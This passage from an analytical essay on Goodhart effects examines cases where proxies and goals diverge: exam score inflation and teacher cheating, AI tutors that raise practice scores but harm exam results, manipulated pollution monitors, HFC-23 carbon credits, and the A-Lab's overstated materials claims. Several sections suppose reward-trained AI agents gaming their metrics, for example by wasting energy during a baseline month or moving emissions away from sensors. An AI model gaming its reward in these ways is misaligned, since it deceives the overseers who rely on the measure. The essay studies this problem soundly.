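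Averaging greatly reduces this noise. Kane and Staiger could predict more than twice as much of the variation in later performance by using a weighted average of several years' scores, and a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement. A tutoring agent that learned from many thousands of pupils would also average away most of this noise, but averaging doesn't correct for scores that rise for every pupil without a matching rise in knowledge.

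### A test the teachers had stopped preparing for

Researchers call this score inflation. They detect it with an independent test, sometimes called an audit test, which covers the same subject but gives nobody a reason to prepare for it. Pupils who have learned more maths should do better on both tests, but if they have learned only how to do well on the rewarded one, their scores on the independent test will rise less.

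In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban district that had used one commercial test ("Test C") until 1986 and then switched to another ("Test B"). Scores fell at the switch, but maths scores recovered over the next few years. In 1990 the researchers gave the old Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 of the district's schools.

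The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the national average for the spring of third grade and each 0.1 is about a month of schooling. In maths, the typical school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986. It scored 3.7 on Test B the following year and about 4.3 by 1990, so the district seemed to have recovered. On Test C, however, the typical school scored 3.83 in 1990, four months below its 1986 level. Test C also had older and easier norms. With up-to-date norms, its 1990 score was 3.7, six months below the Test B score that year.

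Lack of effort on a test without consequences probably doesn't explain the lower scores on Test C. Koretz and colleagues gave another sample of pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind and no consequences, and the scores differed from the official ones by no more than a month. The schools' intake had also changed little on average. When the same pupils took both tests, the median pupil was at the 67th national percentile in maths on Test B and 16 points lower on Test C.

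The evidence for reading was mixed. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months since 1986. But in 1990 the typical school did about as well on Test C as on Test B, where reading scores had barely risen since the switch.

Kentucky is the better-known example, though the evidence is less clear. Kane and Staiger cite a 1998 study by Koretz and Barron, which found that fourth-grade maths gains between 1992 and 1996 were four times as large on the state's own test as on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with low stakes for schools. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. In a survey of Kentucky teachers, more than half said that familiarity with the test and work with practice materials had been important in raising scores, while only 16% said the same of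 broad improvements in knowledge and skills.

But Kentucky's test put more weight on general problem-solving and NAEP put more on specific mathematical knowledge, so some gap could have appeared without any inflation. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept that a simple comparison of two tests is useful only when the disparity is very large. A fourfold difference is probably large enough. The urban district is still the stronger case because its comparison includes the same test in two different years.

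Much of this looks like a causal Goodhart effect. Teaching a child to recognise the layout of a question raises the score without teaching most of the subject. In an old example from New Jersey, which Kane and Staiger retell, 86% of pupils passed when they had to add decimals written one above the other, but only 46% did when the numbers were side by side. A teacher who knows that the numbers on the test are always stacked can drill that format and skip the other. The same thing happens with whole subjects. When Kentucky tested science in fourth grade and maths in fifth, teachers spent more time on each subject in the grade where it was tested.

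Exam results can also show an extremal Goodhart effect. A test score is a decent guide to knowledge when teachers cover the whole syllabus and the test samples from it. Under strong pressure, teaching changes until this is no longer true, and the old correlation between scores and knowledge no longer applies. The outlying schools in the urban district fit this pattern. The best school on Test B had a median of 8.4 in maths, while no school's median on Test C was above 5.1, and one school scored more than three years lower on Test C than on Test B. Some of this gap would appear anyway, because the top of any ranking includes scores inflated by luck and Test B's scale stretches out high scores. But Koretz and colleagues noticed that the outliers moved further out each year, which suggests that test preparation contributed.

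*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the whole account and blames inflated scores on lax test security, regardless of the stakes. That may be true in some places, but it doesn't fit the urban district well, because pupils who had seen the questions in advance should have done noticeably worse on the parallel form. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because the researchers promised the district anonymity and did not name the tests.

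### How to catch a cheating teacher

Some teachers changed pupils' answers instead of coaching them. After an exam in Chicago, staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them a chance to alter answers. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates how many did so, using every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave between 1993 and 2000, from more than 40,000 classroom-years.

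They looked for two signs. One was a jump in scores that did not last, since pupils who never learned the material should fall back the following year. For each class they ranked the gains from 0 to 1 against other classes and computed

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 50th percentile in both years gets 0.5. A class at the 98th percentile one year, whose pupils are at the 5th percentile the next year, gets about 1.86.

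The other sign was odd patterns in the answers. A hurried teacher tends to correct answers to the same run of questions for many pupils, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt calculated how unlikely the most suspicious block in each class was, given the pupils' backgrounds and their past and future scores. They also measured how closely answers agreed across the class, whether that agreement was concentrated on certain questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

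Either sign can appear without cheating. A lucky year can make a class's scores jump and then fall back, and a teacher who spent months on fractions can leave a class with unusual answers. In honest classrooms, the two signs are only weakly related. Jacob and Levitt measured this relationship among classes with moderately unusual answers, where cheating should be rare, and used it to predict how many classes with the most unusual answers would also have scores that jumped and fell back. Far more did than predicted, and they took the excess as their estimate of cheating, which was between 3.4 and 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on the cut-offs.

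The true figure is likely to be higher. In simulations that corrected six answers for half of a class, the method detected fewer than 60% of cases, and it hardly ever picked up smaller changes. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher, whose pupils had made the same gain honestly, only 2% of the time.

In 2002 the Chicago schools let Jacob and Levitt test their method of detecting cheating on more than 100 classrooms. A few weeks after the official exam, the pupils sat another under conditions that ruled out cheating. The classes that Jacob and Levitt had picked as most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading on the official exam, about twice the city average of 14.3, but only 12.6 points when measured by the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answers had gained 20.6 points on the official exam and 21.1 on the retest.

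Cheating also rose where the incentives were stronger. From 1996, Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it began to hold back pupils who scored below a minimum. In classes one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about half a percentage point, from a baseline of 1.1%. Strong classes, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. Teachers were also about 50% more likely to cheat if they supervised their own pupils' exam, which gave them more opportunity, and 65% less likely if they taught mixed-grade classes, where they would have had to alter two different exam papers.

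Altering an answer sheet is both causal and adversarial under the rule for sorting cases. So is coaching by a teacher who wants a bonus, because she is responding to the metric with aims of her own. But the two need different remedies. Jacob and Levitt think that ordinary exam security could greatly reduce the cheating at fairly low cost. It would not prevent coaching, or some stranger tactics they mention, such as feeding pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during exams.

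### What pupils did learn

Test scores still had some value as a measure of learning. Most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of cheating, and some teachers produced very large gains that held up on a closely supervised retest.

The best-known successes were in North Carolina and Texas, which both had prominent accountability schemes. Between 1992 and 2000, maths scores on NAEP rose by 0.6 standard deviations in both fourth and eighth grade in North Carolina. In Texas they rose by about 0.5 in fourth grade and 0.3 in eighth. The national rise was less than a quarter of a standard deviation. Coaching for the state exam is unlikely to explain these gains, because NAEP is an independent test.

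It is harder to say that accountability caused the gains. Both states had begun to exclude more pupils from the NAEP sample, and North Carolina's exclusion rate rose by 10 percentage points. Kane and Staiger estimated the largest effect this could have by assuming that the 13% of pupils North Carolina excluded in 2000 would all have scored at the very bottom. Leaving them out would then raise the average by 0.25 standard deviations. The state's eighth-grade scores had risen by 0.42 standard deviations more than the country's, so exclusion can't be the whole explanation. But North Carolina's progress did not speed up after 1997, when it began paying schools for results, and Ohio made impressive gains without financial incentives.

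The Texas record caused a public dispute. *RAND versus RAND*, in Education Next, recounts that one team at the research institute RAND celebrated the state's NAEP gains, while another found them small and close to the national average. Scores on the state's own test were rising sharply at the time. Kentucky looks better over a longer period. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the state's NAEP reading scores rose between 1994 and 1998, even after a researcher allowed for excluded pupils.

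*Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the widest recent comparison of state tests with NAEP, suggests that score inflation is real but usually modest. From 2009 to 2024, state scores outpaced NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Over eight years that would add up to 0.2, nearly as much as the national gain in fourth-grade maths during the 1990s. Inflation need not account for all of the gap, since the tests also differ in content. Even so, after correction for measurement error, the correlation between the two sets of trends was between 0.74 and 0.83. In some cases, an adjusted estimate from the state test reflected a state's true progress on NAEP better than its observed NAEP result did, because NAEP tests a fairly small sample.

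That adjustment is possible only because there is a test, NAEP, that schools have little reason to prepare for. Even NAEP may overstate American schools' progress. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* points out that gains on NAEP were two to three times as large as those on two international tests.

Kane and Staiger conclude that accountability may still be worthwhile. A school's reward for raising its pupils' scores is a small fraction of what the extra learning could add to those pupils' later earnings, so even a wasteful incentive might pay for itself. The argument depends on pupils actually learning more, and the evidence that they do is reasonable in North Carolina and weaker elsewhere.

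### AI tutors and unaided exams

An AI tutor can raise a score by helping each pupil with every question, which a teacher with a class of thirty can't do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how this affects learning in a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2025). After a teacher had reviewed a maths topic, pupils worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without any help. During the practice, one group had only their notes and textbook, a second could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, and a third had a guarded version of GPT-4 that was given teachers' guidance on each problem and instructions to offer hints instead of answers.

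Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than with notes alone, and 127% higher with the guarded tutor. On the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had used only notes. Pupils who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as those who had used only notes.

An agent rewarded for practice scores would have concluded that both tutors were excellent, although one was harmful and the other had no clear benefit on the exam. The chatbot raised practice scores by supplying answers, which is a simple causal Goodhart effect and required no cheating or misreporting. Asking the pupils would not have helped much, because those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less.

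Other trials have been more encouraging. Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, judged by tests they took straight afterwards. This conflicts with the Turkish result less than it might seem to, because the AI replaced the lesson at Harvard, whereas in Turkey every pupil had the teacher's lesson and the AI only helped with practice.

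A World Bank study, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), followed secondary pupils in Nigeria who used a chatbot in teacher-guided after-school sessions for six weeks. Their scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with pupils who had no such sessions. Some of that gain may be due to the extra hours of teaching. But the pupils also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exams, which covered much more than the programme had, so they had learned more than how to pass the programme's own test.

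A reward based on unaided exams would therefore avoid the failure in Turkey, but an AI tutor could still drill pupils on whatever the exam tests, as the teachers in the urban district did. To detect this, a company would need to give a random sample of pupils a different exam that is never used in the reward. It would also have to avoid training on the second exam, even after the first had stopped being informative.

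## Pollution readings and carbon credits as measures of environmental progress

A reward based on air-quality readings can be gamed, although it may look safer than one based on exam results because a monitor records what is in the air and can't be coached like a pupil. People decide where a monitor stands, when it runs and who reports its readings, and governments have sometimes used that control to improve their own numbers. Researchers can often detect this because satellites observe the same air independently.

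### China's switch to automated monitors

Chinese city leaders' chances of promotion depend partly on meeting central government targets, and cleaner air became an important one. Until about 2013, each city's own environmental bureau collected the pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or write down a lower number.

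The central government then automated the network. Stations sent it their readings in real time, and the system raised an alert when neighbouring stations disagreed. Most of the money went on instruments for pollutants that cities had not measured before. The equipment for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same, so if reported PM10 jumped at the switch to automation while the air did not change, the earlier reports must have been too low.

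Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, looked for such a jump at 654 stations in 123 cities, which switched on different dates. Their method, a regression discontinuity design, fits one trend to the readings before the switch and another to the readings after it, and measures the gap between the two at the switch date. In simplified form,

P(t) = a + β·A(t) + f(t − T) + error

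where P(t) is reported PM10 on day t, T is the day of the switch, A(t) is 0 before that day and 1 from then on, and f is the trend, which may differ on the two sides. Pollution varies with the season and the weather, but it has no reason to leap on the day a city changes its reporting system. The size of the leap, β, is therefore an estimate of how much the old system had left out.

Reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues estimated the rise at 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after the switch. If the later readings are accurate, the earlier reports had captured only about 65% of the PM10 in the air. They cite an estimate that a permanent increase of 35 micrograms per cubic metre shortens the average life by more than two years.

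Several checks support this interpretation. Neither satellite measurements nor the monitors at American consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump at the switch. The new system also required more hours of data for each daily figure, but that change alone could not have produced the jump. Cities could switch before their deadline, so officials might have picked a clean season to disguise the correction, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched exactly on the deadline. This may be because the deadlines fell in January, when Chinese air is near its dirtiest.

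The best clue to motive is in the readings for other pollutants. The central government judged cities by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time, so there was little to gain from underreporting anything else. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% at the switch, and reported sulphur dioxide did not change significantly, whereas careless record-keeping would probably have affected all three pollutants alike.

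Only some cities underreported. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was positive and statistically significant in 33. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary of the published version, gives the average jump across cities as 28.2 micrograms. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air tended to underreport more, so the old figures were least reliable where pollution was worst. Residents had relied on those figures too. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, although publicity about air pollution also increased then and may explain some of the rise.

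Falsifying a report is both causal and adversarial under the rule for sorting cases, because the officials changed the record without changing the air. The remedy worked even though they still needed low numbers for promotion, because it took away much of their control over the record. Of the cases so far, this is the strongest evidence that better measurement can close part of a proxy gap.

### Interference with automated monitors

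Real-time reporting protects a reading only after the instrument has produced it. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, report that some cities then manipulated the air reaching the sensors. They often sprayed water nearby, which brings particles down much as rain does. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose.

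In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. Cities could no longer run the monitors, but they could still do business with the firms that did. Fisman and colleagues collected the contracts that local environmental bureaus gave to the six firms. Relative to the other five firms, a city's own operator became 16.6 percentage points more likely to receive a contract from that city in a given quarter. The rate before the reform was 12.5%. The increase came mainly from cities whose party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

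After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings at its stations fell by 3.3 to 5%, while satellite measurements of the same places showed no significant change. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the switch to automation, because cities chose whether and when to sign. However, readings showed no sign of falling before the contracts, which makes it less plausible that cities were simply rewarding operators for earlier leniency.

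The contracts may also have affected the air itself. Once a city signed one, its regulators took less action against polluting firms near the stations, relative to firms further away. Among the cities that started with the dirtiest air, those that signed contracts ended up with fine-particle levels about 0.56 micrograms higher, as measured by satellite, than those that didn't. An earlier study had credited real-time monitoring with lowering these levels by 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms. Fisman and colleagues call their comparison a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but it suggests that the contracts could have cancelled most or all of that benefit.

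A city's pollution readings can also mislead when the improvement they record is real. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to find where Chinese air became cleaner after monitoring was automated. Pollution next to the automated monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas further away. According to HKUST (2025), a university bulletin that summarises the research, the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. The air around the monitors had improved, so an inspection of the instruments would have found nothing wrong, but the readings had become less representative of the air that most residents breathed.

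### Cleaner air on monitored days

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitors to decide whether a county meets the national limits on particle pollution. If a county fails, its factories face tighter rules and the government can block highway funding. Running a particle monitor every day costs about twice as much as running it one day in six, so the agency lets many sites use the cheaper schedule and publishes the dates a year ahead.

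Sampling one day in six adds noise to average pollution readings but does not bias them, as long as pollution is unrelated to the monitoring schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested this condition with satellite data from 2001 to 2013 for 1,193 sites on the one-in-six schedule. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It stayed level through the five unmonitored days, dipped on the monitored day, and then returned to its earlier level.

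The gap is hard to explain innocently, because the six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn and nothing else in the economy is likely to follow it. Zou also found no gap around sites that measured every day or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that no standard covered, where nobody had a reason to game the schedule. When the EPA retired 490 of the one-in-six-day sites, the gap there disappeared because the air became dirtier on the days that had been monitored.

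A difference of 1.6% is small. If pollution on a monitored day is 1, the true average over the cycle is

(1 + 5 × 1.016) / 6 ≈ 1.013

so the monitor understates the average by about 1.3%. But the gap was not constant. It was close to zero when a county's air had recently been good, and it exceeded 7% when the previous month's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit. At 7%, the understatement is about 5.5%. The schedule therefore distorted the readings most when a county was in danger of breaking the limit, which is when regulators most needed them.

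Many separate polluters would find it hard to coordinate, so Zou suspects that local governments played a part. Many local governments issue public warnings on high-pollution days, asking people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That difference amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings alone can't explain the gap. Large gaps were more likely in places with many wood-product factories, which often run below capacity and can presumably cut back for a day.

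More frequent sampling seems to help. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant. But even continuous monitors can be switched off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for shutdowns that looked strategic, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

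### Making a waste gas in order to destroy it

In all these cases, someone interfered with the readings or the air around the instrument. The HFC-23 credits went wrong even though regulators paid for a real quantity that was fairly easy to measure.

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Weight for weight, it warms the climate 11,700 times as much as carbon dioxide. Chemical plants can burn it at little cost instead of releasing it. The Clean Development Mechanism, set up under the Kyoto Protocol, gave plants in developing countries a reason to do so. They received a credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in another gas, that they kept out of the atmosphere, and could sell the credits to industrialised countries that needed to meet emissions targets.

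Suppose a plant produces and releases 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. It installs an incinerator, burns all 100 tonnes and earns 1.17 million credits. The buyers then emit 1.17 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that they would otherwise have had to cut. So far the exchange is fair, because the plant's reduction matches the buyers' extra emissions.

If the plant changes its operations to make 150 tonnes of the waste gas and burns it all, it earns 1.755 million credits. The extra 50 tonnes would not have existed without the scheme, so burning them does not reduce emissions. The plant has still sold 585,000 credits for burning them, and the buyers' emissions rise by that amount.

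If D is the quantity destroyed and B is the baseline, the quantity the plant would have released without the scheme, the proxy gap in credits is

11,700 × (D − B)

A meter on the incinerator measures D, but B describes a hypothetical year and can't be measured, so regulators had to estimate it. The obvious evidence was the plant's output, which the plant controlled.

*HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, estimates that profits from the credits were up to five times those from selling the refrigerant. This gave plants a strong incentive to produce the waste gas for the credits. Regulators had anticipated some of this. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) notes that the scheme had basic safeguards, aimed mainly at establishing a realistic baseline, including limits on how much gas was eligible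 for credits.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that several plants' refrigerant production matched the eligible amount every year, although it had been lower or more variable before the credits began (EIA, 2010). Demand alone would be unlikely to produce that match. The World Bank, which had invested in these credits, defended the crediting method, and the campaigners were not neutral either. But Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, reached a similar conclusion from the registered projects' own data, which showed that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it.

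Carbon Market Watch (2011) reports that campaigners asked for a revision of the HFC-23 crediting method, and that the United Nations panel responsible for crediting methods confirmed major loopholes. The scheme's Executive Board suspended the method in 2010, and the panel presented a new version in 2011.

A related scheme, Joint Implementation, covered countries with their own emissions targets, including Russia. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined Russian plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, both very potent greenhouse gases. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that the plants' waste gas increased dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. At least two plants had no corresponding rise in their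 main product, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so a boom in sales would not explain their extra waste gas.

According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large Russian projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. This sequence suggests that the safeguards had been holding production down. Schneider and Kollmuss disclose that Schneider sat on the Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism. This gave him a stake in the subject, but one might expect a board member to play down such a flaw rather than exaggerate it.

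Auditing every incinerator would not have revealed this cobra effect, in which plants produce extra waste gas to earn credits for destroying it. The credits did not necessarily increase total emissions, because a cautious baseline also denies plants credit for destroying some gas they would otherwise have released. If these uncredited reductions are about as large as the false ones, total emissions are roughly unchanged. But regulators can't rely on the two errors cancelling out, because plants profit only from increasing the false reductions.

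### Rewarding an agent on carbon dioxide levels

The carbon dioxide reward that Silver and Sutton suggest needs no baseline, because the current amount in the air can be measured without guessing what would otherwise have happened. How well the reward would work depends a great deal on whether it uses the global or local level.

The global carbon dioxide level is hard to fake because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and scientists in many countries measure it. Spraying water around one station or bribing its operator would achieve very little. But the global level also contains almost no information about what any one agent has done. One part per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere weighs about 7.8 billion tonnes, so an agent that prevents a million tonnes of emissions lowers the level by at most 0.00013 parts per million. The yearly rise can easily vary by half a part per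 million, about 4,000 times the agent's effect, for natural reasons such as how much carbon forests and oceans absorb.

A learning agent would mostly be responding to the weather. In the fitness-plan example, half of a high score was real benefit. If an agent's possible strategies typically differ by a million tonnes and the natural variation is half a part per million, the real share of a high score is about one part in 15 million, which is an extreme regressional effect. Averaging over thousands of pupils would help a tutoring company, but there is only one atmosphere, so the agent can't observe the same year without its own actions. An agent that advised a very large emitter and could prevent a billion tonnes a year would have a visible effect within a few years, although the reading would still depend on everyone else's efforts and on luck.

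The delay makes learning harder still. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so closing a power station only slows the rise in its level. Many of the most useful measures, such as building a railway or developing a cheaper battery, also take years to reduce emissions. With a reward every day and a discount factor of 0.999, a reduction ten years away counts for about 2.6% as much as one today. The agent would therefore prefer small, quick reductions to much larger ones later unless its designers set the discount factor even closer to 1. It would then have to work out which of thousands of earlier decisions had produced each change.

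Designers might therefore choose local readings, because a sensor beside a factory responds within minutes and mostly reflects what that factory does. But an agent that controls the factory could lower the reading without cutting emissions by building a taller chimney, running the furnaces when the wind blows away from the sensor, or moving production to a site without one. Moving ordinary air pollution away from a monitor in a crowded district may spare some people's lungs, but moving carbon dioxide emissions does nothing for the climate, because a tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted.

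Another option is to reward the agent for emissions it has prevented, which again requires a baseline. If an agent that manages a building's heating is rewarded for every unit of energy it saves compared with its first month, it has a reason to waste energy in that month. Using a period before the agent was installed prevents this, but that baseline becomes less relevant as the building's use changes, and updating it gives the agent a reason to waste energy again. It would be better to install the agent in a random half of several hundred similar buildings and compare their fuel bills with those of the rest. The agent then can't alter the baseline, provided that it can't influence the other buildings or move energy use into them.

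Even a perfect measure of carbon dioxide would leave out the other greenhouse gases. An agent rewarded only for cutting carbon dioxide would gain nothing from destroying HFC-23, and it might switch to processes that release less carbon dioxide but more of a gas that warms the climate more. Its designers could bring the reward closer to the goal by weighting each gas by how much it warms the climate. But if the agent earned credit for each tonne destroyed, this weighting would give it as much credit for a tonne of HFC-23 as for 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, as it did for the chemical plants.

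## Laboratory measurements of new materials and circuits

City officials, teachers and chemical plants all gained from a better number, but measurements can also mislead when the machines producing them gain nothing from the result. This happened in two cases where the instruments worked properly. In 2023 a robotic laboratory reported making dozens of new compounds, based on X-ray measurements that could not show the compounds were new. About twenty years earlier, circuits that were supposed to oscillate scored well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers.

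### How the A-Lab made and identified its powders

The *SDL Futures Workshop Report* (2025) defines a self-driving laboratory as a combination of software that proposes experiments and learns from the results, and hardware that carries them out. One such laboratory, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders such as oxides and phosphates. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 17-day run in which the A-Lab tried 353 recipes.

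The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The researchers chose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable, and that were missing from the main catalogue of crystals known from experiments. They left out any that would react with air.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five sets of ingredients, by analogy with how chemists had made similar compounds. Another model suggested the heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. If the target made up no more than half of the product, another algorithm identified which intermediate compounds had hindered the reaction and proposed a recipe that avoided them.

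The yield was inferred from X-ray diffraction. The atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, which scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, and chemists use the resulting pattern of peaks to help identify the compound. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds of the same elements. The software ran this comparison 100 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and took the most common answer.

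A separate program then checked that answer by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure's details to match the measured pattern as closely as possible. The researchers had trained this program by reinforcement learning to minimise the mismatch. The A-Lab's metric was therefore the target's share of the sample according to the best-fitting set of structures, while the goal was to make a compound that nobody had made before.

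The paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%.

### What the diffraction patterns could not show

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected soon after publication and then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a detailed reanalysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They digitised the published diffraction plots and fitted the data again, without remaking any of the compounds. The digitised data were poorer than the originals.

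The analysis covered 43 compounds: the 41 in the headline claim and two more that had needed human help. In seven of the samples, the target made up less than half of the product. The analysis found at least one fault in 35 of the other 36.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, whose pattern fits known compounds mixed with leftover ingredients |
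| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The compound was already known | 3 | MgTi₄(PO₄)₆, which chemists reported in 1993 |

The most common fault, missing evidence of order, began in the database. Its calculations give every atom a fixed place in the repeating arrangement, because they cannot represent a place that holds magnesium in one part of the crystal and nickel in another. In real crystals, similar metals often share places at random. The database can therefore list an ordered version of a material as "theoretical" when chemists have known the disordered version for decades.

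Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help, shows how this works. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern had none. Leeman and colleagues then used the size of the repeating unit. In a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, its length a (in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre) changes almost in a straight line with the nickel share x:

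a = 4.214 − 0.0422x

The A-Lab's structure file gives a length of 4.203, so x is about 0.26, or roughly one nickel atom for every three of magnesium. The sample had the intended elements in the intended proportions, but it was an ordinary member of a family of mixed oxides that chemists had long studied.

Sometimes the A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have distinguished the predicted ordered compound from the known disordered one. For a compound of lead, tin and antimony, the two versions have almost identical X-ray patterns. For a compound of magnesium, vanadium and copper, the peak that would reveal the order lies at 9.3 degrees, so the scans, which began at 10 degrees, missed it.

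Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%. They concluded that none of these compounds was new, because other chemists had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement", but he said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that he also offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients.

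In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They had refitted the diffraction patterns by hand, and independent reviewers had checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The paper now claims success for 36 of 57 targets (63%), and its title says "inorganic" instead of "novel".

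The correction withdraws the claim that made the paper famous, but its 63% success rate is still far above the 5% from Leeman and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from what each side counts as success. The corrected paper accepts an ordered or a partially disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues reject this standard because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour. Their objection matters to anyone who chose a target for its calculated properties, since the calculation describes the ordered crystal. The looser standard seems reasonable for testing whether robots can follow a recipe and get roughly the intended substance. The two sides also disagree about the quality of some fits. New samples would resolve that more easily than further analysis of the old data.

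The A-Lab caught some errors in the simulations. Every attempt to make the lanthanum–manganese oxide La₅Mn₅O₁₆ produced the simpler LaMnO₃ instead. The database rated LaMnO₃ as highly unstable, although chemists have often made it. Szymanski and colleagues infer that the calculation was wrong about LaMnO₃ and so made the target look more stable than it was. An agent rewarded only by a materials simulator, a kind of reward Silver and Sutton suggest, would not have discovered this.

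### Classifying the A-Lab's error

The ordering error looks mostly extremal, of the kind Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Treating every crystal as ordered is a simplification that does little harm when the compounds being compared have clearly different patterns. But the search for stable compounds missing from the catalogue of known ones favoured candidates for which the simplification fails.

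Noise may account for some of the other errors, which would make them a regressional effect. The A-Lab tried about six recipes per target and stopped when one appeared to work, so a false match had several chances to occur. Nobody has measured how often a failed recipe looks like a success, but if the rate were 2%, six failed recipes would produce at least one false success with probability 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%.

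A causal effect seems less likely, because the same software would have misread the same patterns if the A-Lab had selected existing powders instead of making them. The eight swapped structures are harder to classify. Changing the reference structure improves the fit without changing the powder, which resembles metric manipulation. But according to the original paper, the team used disordered structures when it suspected disorder, and the disordered structure was probably correct for many samples.

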